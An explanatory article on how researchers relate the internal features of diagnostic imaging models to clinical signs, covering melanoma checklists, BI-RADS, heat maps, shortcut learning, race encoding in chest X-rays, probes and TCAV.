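# Relating what a diagnostic model has learned to the signs clinicians recognise

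## What does a diagnostic model learn, and what does a clinician call a sign?

A diagnostic model is a computer program that turns a scan, a photograph, a microscope slide or a set of blood results into a diagnosis, usually given as a probability. Most current models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. During training, a computer adjusts the constants in that arithmetic over thousands of labelled examples until the outputs match the labels. Nobody programs the network with a description of a tumour. It develops its own internal measures of an image, which may not correspond to anything doctors have a word for. Doctors learn a vocabulary of findings, which they use to reason, write reports and justify an operation to a patient. Relating the network's measures to these findings is part of explainable AI, the study of why AI systems give the answers they do.

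Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that makes deeper layers of the skin visible, and scores the photograph using a checklist for melanoma, a form of skin cancer. A model turns the same photograph into a number between 0 and 1. Even if both results point to melanoma, we don't yet know whether they do so for related reasons.

### Signs, checklists and lexicons

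A clinical sign is a finding, or a recurring pattern of findings, that trained clinicians can recognise, name and act on. One example is the atypical pigment network. The pigment in many moles forms a honeycomb of brown lines, which is how the ridges on the underside of the outer skin layer look from above, according to dermoscopedia's *Dermoscopic structures (full text)*. Neagu, in *Melanoma*, calls the network atypical when its lines vary in width and darkness and its holes vary in size and shape; an atypical network often also stops abruptly at the edge of the mole.

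Giuseppe Argenziano and colleagues built this sign and six others into a scoring system in 1998. The teaching page *7-Point Checklist* gives the definition and odds ratio for each sign. The odds ratio is the odds of melanoma in moles with the sign divided by the odds in moles without it.

| Sign | Appearance through the dermatoscope | Odds ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | Uneven mesh with thick lines | 5.19 | 2 |
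| Blue-whitish veil | Merging grey-blue to whitish-blue haze | 11.1 | 2 |
| Atypical vascular pattern | Dotted or irregular linear vessels | 7.42 | 2 |
| Irregular streaks | Merging lines, separate from the network | 3.01 | 1 |
| Irregular pigmentation | Dark areas of uneven shape or spread | 4.90 | 1 |
| Irregular dots and globules | Spots of varied size, unevenly scattered | 2.93 | 1 |
| Regression structures | White scar-like areas, blue-grey areas, or both | 3.89 | 1 |

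Signs with an odds ratio above 5 get two points, the rest get one, and a total of three or more counts as melanoma. This scoring is crude because the veil gets the same two points as the atypical network despite having twice its odds ratio, while irregular pigmentation, at 4.90, gets only one. Each sign also has a counterpart in the tissue (sheets of heavily pigmented cells lie beneath the veil, for instance), so a pathologist can look for it under the microscope once a surgeon has removed the mole.

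The researchers first tried the signs on 117 melanomas and 225 atypical but harmless moles. *Seven Point Checklist*, by De Rosa, Russo and colleagues, reports that the 3-point threshold has a sensitivity of 95% (the share of melanomas it catches) and a specificity of 75% (the share of harmless moles it clears). At those rates, about 111 melanomas and 56 harmless moles in such a collection would reach the threshold. One mole in De Rosa and colleagues' teaching set has an atypical network (2 points), brown-black blotches (1) and an area of regression (1). Its total of 4 makes it suspicious, and it proved to be a melanoma one millimetre thick. Another shows only regression and scores 1, but they recommend a biopsy because extensive regression is alarming by itself, so dermatologists evidently do not rely on the total alone. That mole, too, was a melanoma, at an early stage.

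A revised version of the checklist also lowers the threshold for removal to one sign of any kind. *Seborrheic Keratosis‐Like Melanoma* reports on 60 melanomas of a variant that resembles a common harmless growth. All 60 showed at least one of the seven signs and so qualified for removal, although only half had an atypical network. The lower threshold reduces specificity, which De Rosa and colleagues put at 45 to 48% for the revised rule.

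General practitioners in Britain use a different list under nearly the same name. In NICE's *Suspected cancer*, the guideline on referral for England's health service, a change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour score two points each. A diameter of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score one each. A total of three or more means referral on the suspected cancer pathway. NHS Scotland adds the "ugly duckling", a mole that stands out from the patient's others. One photograph of one mole cannot show a change in size, an itch or the patient's other moles, so a model that receives only that photograph cannot use these signs directly, however well it performs.

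A specialty needs a lexicon, an agreed list of descriptors, so that a sign means the same thing to everyone. Dermoscopy's vocabulary grew quickly and without a standard. *DEVO*, a project to organise its terms, describes the resulting confusion. Some clinicians use metaphors such as "leaf-like areas", while others build descriptions from five basic elements, such as lines. Radiologists who read mammograms have a stricter system, BI-RADS, which the American College of Radiology maintains. On the college's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), the radiologist chooses one of four shapes and one of four margins for a mass. A "spiculated" margin has lines radiating from the mass, and a "circumscribed" margin is sharply defined along at least 75% of its length.

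On the same form, the radiologist assigns a final category, which carries a likelihood of cancer and a recommendation. "Probably benign" means a likelihood of at most 2% and usually a follow-up after six months, whereas "suspicious" calls for a tissue sample. The purpose, according to Hudnall in *Access on the Go*, is to let radiologists communicate clearly and consistently with referring physicians. A committee revises the terms from time to time, and the 2025 manual replaced the 2013 edition. Asking whether a model recognises a sign therefore means asking about the sign as defined in a particular edition of a particular lexicon.

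### From photograph to score

The model receives a photograph of the mole as a grid of pixels. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is about three million numbers. In *Do Segmentation Encoders Learn Diagnostic Representations?*, Guinea-Pérez et al. (2026) feed images of this size through an encoder, the large part of a network that condenses the input layer by layer. The encoder turns each photograph into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. A much smaller network, the classifier, then turns the embedding into a diagnosis.

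In the simplest kind of classifier the last step is a weighted sum:

score = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₇₆₈z₇₆₈ + b)

Here z₁ to z₇₆₈ are the numbers in the embedding, the weights w and the constant b are learned in training, and the function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Guinea-Pérez et al. use a classifier with more layers, but its only input is also the embedding.

A feature is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that responds to some property of the input. It can be a single number that rises when the mole is dark, but often it is a combination of many numbers, each of which is also part of other combinations. The numbers are unlabelled, and their order has no meaning outside the model that produced them. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) compares four encoders whose embeddings contain 512, 768, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, and there is no reason to expect the three-hundredth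 number in one to respond to the same property as the three-hundredth in another.

Developers now often take the encoder from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. One of the four encoders in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, DINOv3, was trained on everyday images and not designed for dermatology. Two others, DermLIP and MONET, were trained on skin images paired with text. In studies of this type, researchers freeze the encoder and train only what comes after it, so the features are fixed before the system is trained to identify diseases such as melanoma.

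Training rewards any property that predicts the label, including shortcuts, which predict it in the training data without reflecting the disease. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a mole they intend to remove. If ink accompanies melanoma often enough in the training photographs, a feature for ink will lower the model's error, just as a feature for the pigment network will. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a 2026 review for radiologists, describes a starker case in which models for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, relied on the chest drain that doctors had already inserted to treat it.

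Accuracy figures do not expose this. The usual one is AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random case with the disease above a random case without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 117 melanomas and 225 harmless moles, there are 26,325 pairs of one melanoma and one harmless mole, and an AUROC of 0.9 means the melanoma scores higher in about 23,700 of them. A model that responds to ink can reach 0.9 where doctors mark suspicious moles, then score lower at a clinic where they do not.

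### Heat maps

The most common way to examine how a model reached its score is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the regions of the photograph that most influenced the result. The simplest version calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, probably the best-known method, uses a late layer of the network, which contains coarse grids that each record where in the image some pattern occurs. It estimates how strongly the score responds to each grid, adds the grids together weighted by those strengths, keeps only the positive values and enlarges the result to cover the photograph.

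Heat maps are useful when the feature that matters occupies a distinct region of the image. Wang, Karaman and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, describe how these maps revealed that the letters marking left and right on chest X-rays were driving a model's predictions. For images of moles, *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) reports that the maps highlighted fewer pixels inside the lesion when surgical ink was present, and possibly more over the ink.

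The signs on the checklist are harder to separate, because a pigment network, a veil and uneven pigment can occupy the same square millimetre. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) contrasts them with the tyres and headlights by which a neural network might recognise a car. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young et al. (2019) show a harmless mole that all 30 of their models misclassified as melanoma. The mole contained more than one type of pigment network, which can be a marker of melanoma and might explain the error. The Grad-CAM map covered almost the entire mole, and Young et al. judged it clinically meaningless. *Evaluating Machine Learning-based Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2024) describes the same problem with another type of map, which tended to highlight whole lesions even at different thresholds, so one could not tell whether the classification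 was based on the right features.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised the general objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not reveal what the network does with it. Two models can produce the same map for opposite reasons. For example, in a very simple model A, each pixel of the mole could add 0.1 to the cancer score for every unit of darkness, while in model B each pixel subtracts 0.1. A plain saliency map generally shows the size of the effect but not its direction, so both maps highlight the whole mole evenly, although darkness counts as evidence for cancer in A and against it in B.

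Real models differ in this way. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five melanoma classifiers by generating altered versions of photographs and having two dermatologists describe what had changed. Darker pigment in the mole generally went with a more malignant score, but in ModelDerm, which was trained only on ordinary camera photographs, it went with a more benign score when the images were dermoscopic.

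The heat map may also highlight the wrong place. The radiologists' review distinguishes a plausible explanation, which fits what a clinician expects, from a faithful one, which reflects the computation the model performed. It cites an experiment in which several kinds of heat map barely changed when researchers replaced the model's learned constants with random ones, because the maps mostly followed edges and textures in the image. Young et al. consider this especially dangerous for skin cancer, since dermatologists look for signs at the border of a mole and could mistake a highlighted outline for a diagnostic sign. The radiologists' review also reports that, on mammograms, the peak of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the lesion experts had outlined only 41% of the time.

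### Four questions for any translation

Since a place on the image is too little, an explanation in clinical terms has to connect a feature to a sign. Four questions decide whether it succeeds:

1. Is the sign encoded? That is, can someone read it out of the model's internal numbers?
2. Is it used, so that altering it changes the model's answer?
3. Is its name right, or does the feature respond to something else that often accompanies the sign?
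4. How much of the model's behaviour do the named features account for? This share is their coverage.

A toy model for classifying moles shows why a yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Its embedding has three numbers, which vary independently and by the same amount across photographs. The number *a* rises with an atypical network, *b* with a blue-white haze, and *c* with a pink tint over the whole picture. The classifier computes 0·*a* + 1·*b* + 2·*c*.

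The model encodes the atypical network, since it can be read from *a*. A researcher would normally establish this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the model's internal numbers. But *a* has a weight of zero, so even a very atypical network doesn't change a mole's score. Diagnostic models built on frozen foundation models are likely to encode signs they don't use, because an encoder trained on everyday images retains much that the diagnosis doesn't depend on. DeGrave and colleagues found that three of their five classifiers relied partly on atypical networks in dermoscopic images. The other two may still encode them.

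Increasing the haze in *b* raises the score, so the model uses it. "Blue-whitish veil" is a natural name for this feature but could be wrong. The *7-Point Checklist* page warns that regression can produce blue-whitish areas virtually indistinguishable from the veil. The checklist gives one point for regression and two for the veil, so if *b* responds to both, a dermatologist who reads "veil" on the screen will overrate what the model has found.

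DeGrave and colleagues faced a naming problem of this kind when their dermatologists noted that the skin around the mole had turned pinker in many of the altered photographs. Pink skin may be inflamed, which is a clinical finding, or the camera may have rendered the colours too warmly. The researchers digitally shifted the colour of 20,260 whole images, and the scores moved as expected from the altered photographs, towards benign in one classifier (DeepDerm) and towards malignant in another (Scanoma). This supports calling the feature "colour balance". They could not tell whether a change to darker background skin represented skin tone or lighting, which a regulator would want to know.

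Suppose that *b* responds only to the veil, so that its name is correct. Because the three numbers vary independently and equally, each contributes to the variation in the model's total in proportion to the square of its weight. The squares are 1 for *b* and 4 for *c*, so the veil accounts for a fifth of the variation. An explanation that mentioned only the veil would be true but would leave out the tint, which accounts for the other four fifths.

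Few studies measure how much of a model's performance the identified signals explain. According to an abstract on Stanford's *All Publications* page, the signals identified with DREAM, a method for finding the signals in medical images from which models predict a demographic attribute, explained about 42% of performance in dermatology and about 15% in radiology. Those models were not diagnosing disease, so the percentages do not carry over to a melanoma classifier. DeGrave and colleagues give no such percentage for the classifiers they studied. They let the dermatologists record any difference they noticed and could describe, and acknowledge that this may have missed patterns peculiar to the models.

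## Why does a model's internal language differ from the clinician's?

The dermatologists who worked with DeGrave and colleagues could report only differences they could see and describe. A model can also learn features they could not, because training keeps whatever lowers the model's error on the training labels. Clinicians keep findings they can recognise, teach and act on, so their signs would differ from the model's features even if both had developed from the same images.

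### What training rewards

A training label is usually short. For a chest X-ray, it may be the single word "pneumonia", which a program picked out of the radiologist's report. The label leaves out the white patch in the lower lung that made the radiologist write the word. Some labels don't come from a clinician's reading. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient feels. The patient supplies that label, so training can reward the network for using any property of the knee that goes with pain, including ones radiologists don't grade.

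Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured which properties chest X-ray classifiers depend on. They used 230,697 chest X-rays from one American hospital, six frozen encoders and 24 facts about the patients, such as age, sex and heart failure. For each fact, they subtracted the part of the embedding that a linear formula could predict from that fact. They then retrained a classifier for each of ten X-ray findings and recorded how far its AUROC fell. Removing heart failure caused the largest average fall, 0.018. The odds ratio between the fact and the finding, which measures how strongly the two are associated among that hospital's patients, accounted for about half of the variation in these falls. The choice of encoder made no detectable difference. A model trained at a hospital with different patients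 may well depend on different properties, even though the radiologists at both hospitals use the same lexicon.

A model can also add up signals that are too faint to see. Suppose one small patch of an X-ray is brighter by a tenth of a standard deviation in patients with a disease. A radiologist examining that patch would see nothing unusual, and the patch alone gives an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing. Now suppose 400 patches each carry such a difference and vary independently. Summing their brightness makes the difference between the groups 400 times as large but the random spread only 20 times as large (the square root of 400), so the groups lie two standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.92. Real patches are not independent, so the gain is smaller.

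Some of what predicts the label comes from the hospital rather than the patient's body, as with the chest drain that indicated a collapsed lung. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, cites pneumonia and COVID-19 models that learned to recognise which institution had taken the X-ray. The institution helps predict the disease whenever the disease is more common at one institution than at another. If a dataset had equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals, with pneumonia in 30% of the images from the first and 10% of those from the second, a model that recognised only the hospital would reach an AUROC of 0.66.

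### Several features in one number

Even a feature that matches a clinical sign may be hard to find, because a network can store more features than it has numbers to store them in. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. A blue-white veil adds (1, 0) to it, irregular streaks add (−0.5, 0.87) and surgical ink adds (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these point 120 degrees apart. The next layer tests for a property by multiplying each number in the embedding by the matching number in that property's pair, then adding the two products. The test for the veil gives 1 if only the veil is present and −0.5 if only streaks or only ink is present, so a positive total means a veil. The tests still work when two properties occur together, although their totals drop to 0.5. They fail when all three occur, because the three pairs add up to (0, 0).

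The first of the two numbers, viewed alone, rises with a veil and falls with streaks and with ink. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties, as this one does, and monosemantic if it responds to one recognisable property.

In a larger embedding of 768 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.04, on a scale where identical directions score 1. A network can therefore hold far more than 768 features with little interference, as long as few of them are present in any one image. Many clinical signs meet that condition, since most moles have no veil and most lungs are not collapsed. A lexicon gives each descriptor its own word, but often no single number in the embedding matches that word, even when the model encodes the sign. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to separate the overlapping features.

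### What makes a finding a sign

A finding can become a sign only if people can learn to see it from a description and some examples. It also has to affect what clinicians do next, as a BI-RADS descriptor does. These requirements exclude many findings. Ophthalmologists, for example, have had little reason to learn how men's and women's retinas differ, since they already know the patient's sex. The requirements also keep the terms coarse, so a radiologist chooses one of four categories for a mass's margin, although real margins vary by degrees.

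Even with so few terms, trained readers disagree. *Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon* reports a test of this on contrast-enhanced mammography, in which the patient is first injected with a contrast agent. It produces a low-energy image, which resembles an ordinary mammogram, and a recombined image, which shows where the agent has collected. Three breast radiologists of varying experience described 462 lesions from 421 examinations without knowing the patients' outcomes. They used the first lexicon for contrast images and the edition of the mammography lexicon that the 2025 manual has since replaced.

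The usual measure of agreement is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. By convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. The three radiologists reached 0.65 on the type of lesion, 0.66 on the type of enhancement (how the lesion takes up the contrast agent) and 0.57 on breast density. They reached only 0.42 on the final BI-RADS category from the low-energy images, and their agreement dropped to "fair" when they also used the recombined images.

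Disagreement between readers limits how well any translation can score. If two readers each report a sign in half of all lesions, with a kappa of 0.65, they agree on 82.5% of lesions. A model that reproduced the first reader's judgement perfectly would differ from the second reader's on more than one lesion in six, and a researcher who had only the second reader's labels would count those differences as the model's errors.

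### Race and sex

The clearest evidence that models pick up properties experts cannot see comes from tasks no clinician performs. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social, political and legal construct rather than a stand-in for genetic ancestry. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan, but networks trained on chest X-rays from one source and tested on another reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98. AUROCs were 0.87 to 0.90 for chest CT scans from other hospitals and 0.81 for mammograms.

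The obvious explanations did not account for how well the models predicted race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and the diagnoses recorded for each X-ray gave 0.61 at best. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Bone density differs on average between Black and White patients, so Gichoya and colleagues also capped the brightest pixels, where bone appears, and the AUROC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95. Disease may still contribute, because a network they trained on X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75.

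They then degraded the images. Performance stayed above 0.95 down to a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels and was better than chance even at 4 by 4. Added noise reduced it to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. They also applied a filter that removes broad shapes and keeps only fine texture. Networks trained on the filtered images still performed well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

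The team also found that the information was spread widely across the X-ray, though not evenly. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives results for X-rays divided into a grid of nine squares. With any one square blanked out, the AUROC for telling White patients from others was 0.90 or 0.91. With only one square left, it was 0.87 or 0.88 for squares in the top row but 0.60 for the bottom centre square.

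Banerjee and colleagues also trained a network to detect disease, froze it and fitted a new final layer to predict race from its internal numbers. The new layer achieved AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.86, so the network had encoded race even though it was trained only to diagnose. They worried that such a model might misdiagnose Black patients because of their race, and that a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would have no way to notice.

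Retinal photographs are a similar case with a less charged attribute. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye with an AUROC of 0.97. In 2020 Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues came close to replicating it in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). They used 175,825 photographs and reached an AUROC of 0.93, according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. The model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere, so part of what it had learned was probably specific to its original data.

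The same review shows how little is known about the cue. The important region for Korot and colleagues' model was the fovea, the small pit that gives us our sharpest vision, while for a model by Munk and colleagues it was the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still called the features behind the prediction elusive, even with heat maps and quantitative analysis.

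### What later work found about the cues for race

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each of 298,827 chest X-rays to the percentage of pixels in each shade of grey, discarding the pixels' positions. Using only these percentages, the best model distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUROC of 0.77. Darker shades that roughly correspond to background, skin, muscle and some of the lung were more common in Black patients' images, and shades typical of bone were less common. Faint differences in overall brightness therefore carry some of the information, but networks given whole images reached 0.99, so much of it must be in other features of the image.

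Researchers have also tested whether models predict race indirectly, through other attributes. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, studied ultrasound videos of the heart. Their networks identified sex well, with an AUROC of 0.85 at a second hospital, but identified race less well, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.71. They then varied how strongly race was tied to sex or age in the training data. In one set, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. The AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 across these sets. When they instead trained networks to predict sex or age from data in which those attributes were tied to race, the predictions hardly changed. A network that can recognise a man's heart can therefore appear to recognise race if the White patients are mostly men.

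That explains much of the result in heart ultrasound, but it's not enough for chest X-rays, where age, sex, disease and body build together gave Gichoya and colleagues only 0.65. Medical care may supply further cues. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify chest X-rays by race and selected the images it had confidently labelled White or Asian. A second AI system then described how the two groups differed. Many of the differences it listed involved devices, such as the position of a breathing tube or of a port for injecting drugs. Seven of its ten leading descriptions of the Asian group emphasised normal findings, compared with none of those for the White group.

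Shen and colleagues conclude that factors other than biology largely drive the prediction of race. Their evidence is too weak to support this, because a difference between two groups of X-rays may not be what the network used to separate them. If the patients in one group were sicker, their X-rays would show more tubes whatever the network relied on. The system that describes the differences also makes mistakes. On a test set of 57 pairs of image groups with known differences, its first answer was right 47% of the time.

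Removing parts of the image comes closer to testing cause. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) cropped chest X-rays to a rectangle around the lungs before training a diagnostic network. On X-rays from another hospital, cropping lowered the AUROC for reading race from the network's internal numbers from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUROC for diagnosis fell only from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUROC for race further, to 0.566, but lowered the AUROC for diagnosis to 0.696. On X-rays from the original hospital, cropping did not reduce the encoding of race.

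How much information about race a diagnostic model encodes seems to depend a good deal on how its developers choose and prepare the images. Before any cropping, race was much harder to read from Sutariya and Petersen's diagnostic network than from the one in *Reading Race*, with an AUROC of 0.64 on images from the original hospital compared with 0.80 to 0.86. Both teams had trained the same type of network on the same public collection. Sutariya and Petersen kept one frontal image per patient and randomly rotated and flipped the images during training, among other precautions.

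A model that encodes race also does not necessarily use it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, race could be read from the six encoders with an average AUROC of 0.83. Subtracting it lowered the AUROC for X-ray findings by 0.0015 on average, about a twelfth of the effect of subtracting heart failure. Sex was easier to read, with an AUROC of 0.94, and subtracting it had almost no effect. However, the subtraction removes only what a linear formula captures, and a more flexible network could still recover race afterwards with an AUROC of 0.91. The accuracy of the findings also differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, far more than the subtraction could account for. A model can evidently be less accurate for some racial groups without making much direct use of race.

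### Explanation as communication

Each of these teams searched for a human description of something that a network had learned without one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this problem is general. They write about language models, and they assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. Some concepts belong only to machines, some only to people, and some apparently to both, although Hewitt and colleagues expect even the shared ones to differ on close inspection. They therefore treat explanation as a problem of communication without a common language, and part of their solution is to create new words for concepts that existing words don't capture.

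The medical evidence fits this picture. Whatever reveals a patient's race in an X-ray reduced to fine texture belongs to M alone. If the model receives only a photograph, the itch of a mole belongs to H alone. A model feature that responds to regression as well as to the blue-whitish veil has different boundaries from the dermatologist's sign, so the veil isn't a clear case of a concept that belongs to both. The argument still rests on a premise that Hewitt and colleagues assume without trying to prove. The share of M that overlaps with H could also be large in one specialty and small in another.

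Hewitt and colleagues use a comparison with language to decide how detailed an explanation should be. A word for the exact position of every chair around a table would be precise but useless, because nobody would need it twice. The word "thing" applies to everything, so it conveys almost no information. The words that stay in use are more general than the first and more specific than the second. A complete account of a network's arithmetic is too detailed, like the word for the chairs. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and Hewitt and colleagues note that this was not enough to understand it. A list of a network's answers is too general, since it doesn't show how the network reached them. Clinical signs have the intermediate level of detail that Hewitt and colleagues recommend. A mass can be "spiculated" regardless of how many lines radiate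 from it or how long they are, so the word applies to thousands of patients, yet it still changes what the radiologist does.

Hewitt and colleagues are also concerned about confirmation bias. Researchers hope to find human concepts in networks, and a familiar name makes it easy to believe that they have. For example, a unit in an OpenAI network became known as the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would add a small M to "sentiment" to mark it as the machine's version, a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. A dermatologist could treat "veil" in the same way. Confirmation bias is a danger in medicine because a clinician asked to check an explanation naturally compares it with what clinicians already believe. Shen and colleagues report that radiologists found their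 system's descriptions meaningful and clinically consistent, which makes the descriptions plausible but does not show that they are faithful. A new label cannot show that either, though it keeps the question open. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

### Will better models come to share human concepts?

One objection is that the gap will close by itself. Language models used to struggle to write a coherent paragraph and now write poetry and code, so the overlap between M and H has grown. Larger models trained on more data may continue the trend until M and H fully coincide. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models still react to changes that mean nothing to a person. For example, one irrelevant word in a prompt can completely change the answer. They add that machines that outperform people will probably widen the gap, since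 people do not yet know how to do what those machines do.

The second half of that reply is less well supported in medicine than in chess or Go. A model can outperform radiologists without learning any new concept, by applying the known signs more consistently. A kappa of 0.42 on the final category leaves plenty of room for improvement in consistency. We therefore can't tell from better accuracy whether a model's concepts have moved towards the clinician's or away from them.

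Kim and colleagues' results give some support to each side. Their classifiers depended most on heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), age, acute kidney injury and anaemia. A doctor would consider all five relevant to a chest X-ray, and encoders trained in very different ways led to the same pattern. But the encoders seem to have converged on the associations in one hospital's records, which overlap with medical knowledge but are not identical to it. Training on clinicians' own words did not remove the difference either. CheXzero, another model, trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, also encoded race but depended on it very little. None of these results track a series of models as they improve, as a proper test of the objection would require.

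### Are the existing words enough?

Another objection accepts that the concepts differ but denies that anyone needs new words, since people often extend their knowledge by combining terms they already have. Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept at some length, but they argue that a long description is harder to use than a single word. Without the word "house", a speaker would have to describe walls and a roof every time, and could not form "courthouse" or "houseboat".

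There is good support in medicine for the objection that existing words are enough. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, the ordinary phrase "colour balance" was the right name for a feature that dermatologists had first described as pinker skin. Shen and colleagues' system works entirely in existing radiological terms, but a general-purpose version named the correct difference first in only 2% of the test pairs. A version with medical models and several rounds of checking raised this to 47%. For the hardest pairs the figure was 23%. The test also favoured existing words, because its creators had defined every difference in clinical language before collecting the images. There may be no existing phrase for a feature that a network has developed by itself. For example, standard pathology variables barely explain the scores of one colorectal cancer model, and after eight years of work researchers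 still have no agreed description of how networks recognise sex from images of the retina.

Even an exact description may not help the clinician. Burns and colleagues gave their models the percentage of pixels at each of 255 shades of grey, an input that can be described fully in existing words. A radiologist can understand that description and still be no better at identifying a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray.

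## Does a model use a sign that clinicians already name?

Existing clinical terms may describe at least part of what a diagnostic model has learned, and researchers can test this one sign at a time. They choose a sign, such as the blue-whitish veil, and check whether the model encodes it and whether the model's answer depends on it. They must define the sign for the computer with a set of example images, a measurement such as the width of a blood vessel, or a phrase. The tests don't change the model, so they also work on a finished product if its maker gives access to the model's internal numbers.

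### Probes

The simplest test is a probe. Suppose dermatologists have labelled 200 photographs of moles for whether they show a veil, and half do. A researcher runs each photograph through the frozen model and saves the numbers from one layer. The probe is usually a weighted sum of those numbers, like the last step of a simple diagnostic model, but the researcher fits its weights to the veil labels instead of the diagnosis. The researcher then tests the probe on photographs that weren't used to fit it.

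The new photographs are essential because a layer often has more numbers than there are labelled images. With 768 numbers and 200 photographs, a weighted sum can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) met a milder form of this problem in *Concept attribution*, when they predicted the size of cell nuclei in 300 images from 64 internal numbers. The prediction appeared to explain 34% of the variation in size, but only 16% after a correction for the number of variables.

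Probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a network's successive layers, show where a property becomes detectable. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) applied them to networks for everyday photographs. The probes detected colours well at every layer, but they detected objects and people better in later layers, which combine simpler patterns from earlier ones.

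A successful probe shows only that the model encodes the sign. The diagnosis plays no part in training the probe, so the probe would work equally well if the rest of the model ignored the sign, as the toy model ignored the atypical network. Graziani and colleagues make the same point about their own fits. A probe can also fail when the model does encode the sign, because a weighted sum misses information that the model stores in a more complicated form, as the chest X-ray encoders partly did with race.

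### Concept activation vectors

To find out whether a model uses a sign, researchers have to bring the model's answer back in. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues do this with a concept activation vector, the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates examples of a concept from other examples. Their test, known as TCAV, has five steps:

1. Collect images that show the sign, and a second set of random images.
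2. Run both sets through the model up to one layer and fit a linear classifier that separates them. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the sign and scaled to a length of 1, is the vector *v*.
3. Take an image from the class of interest, such as severe disease, and calculate the gradient *g*. This is a list of how fast the score for severe disease rises as each internal number rises.
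4. Multiply each number in *g* by the matching number in *v* and add the products. The total, *g·v*, is the rate at which the score rises as the internal numbers move towards the sign.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every image in the class, and report the share for which *g·v* is positive.

Suppose a layer has three numbers, and for one patient *g* = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4). If *v* = (0.6, 0, 0.8), then *g·v* = 0.12 + 0 + 0.32 = 0.44. A step of 0.01 towards the sign would raise this patient's score by about 0.0044. If *g·v* is positive for 80 of 100 severe cases, the TCAV score is 0.80.

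A score of 0.80 means little by itself, because any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. In a model whose remaining steps are a weighted sum, *g* is the same for every patient, so even a meaningless direction scores either 0 or 1. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, against different random images, and keep the result only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check removed a spurious finding that dots mattered for recognising zebras. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) also build vectors for sets of random images and use their average score as the baseline.

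The TCAV score is the fraction of patients for whom a sign has a positive effect on the model's output, regardless of the size of that effect. A sign that raises the output by a trivial amount in every patient gets 1.0, while a sign with a large positive effect in 40% of patients and a tiny negative effect in the rest gets 0.4. The score also relies on the gradient, which describes the effect of a very small change and may not predict the effect of a large one, such as a veil that covers half a mole.

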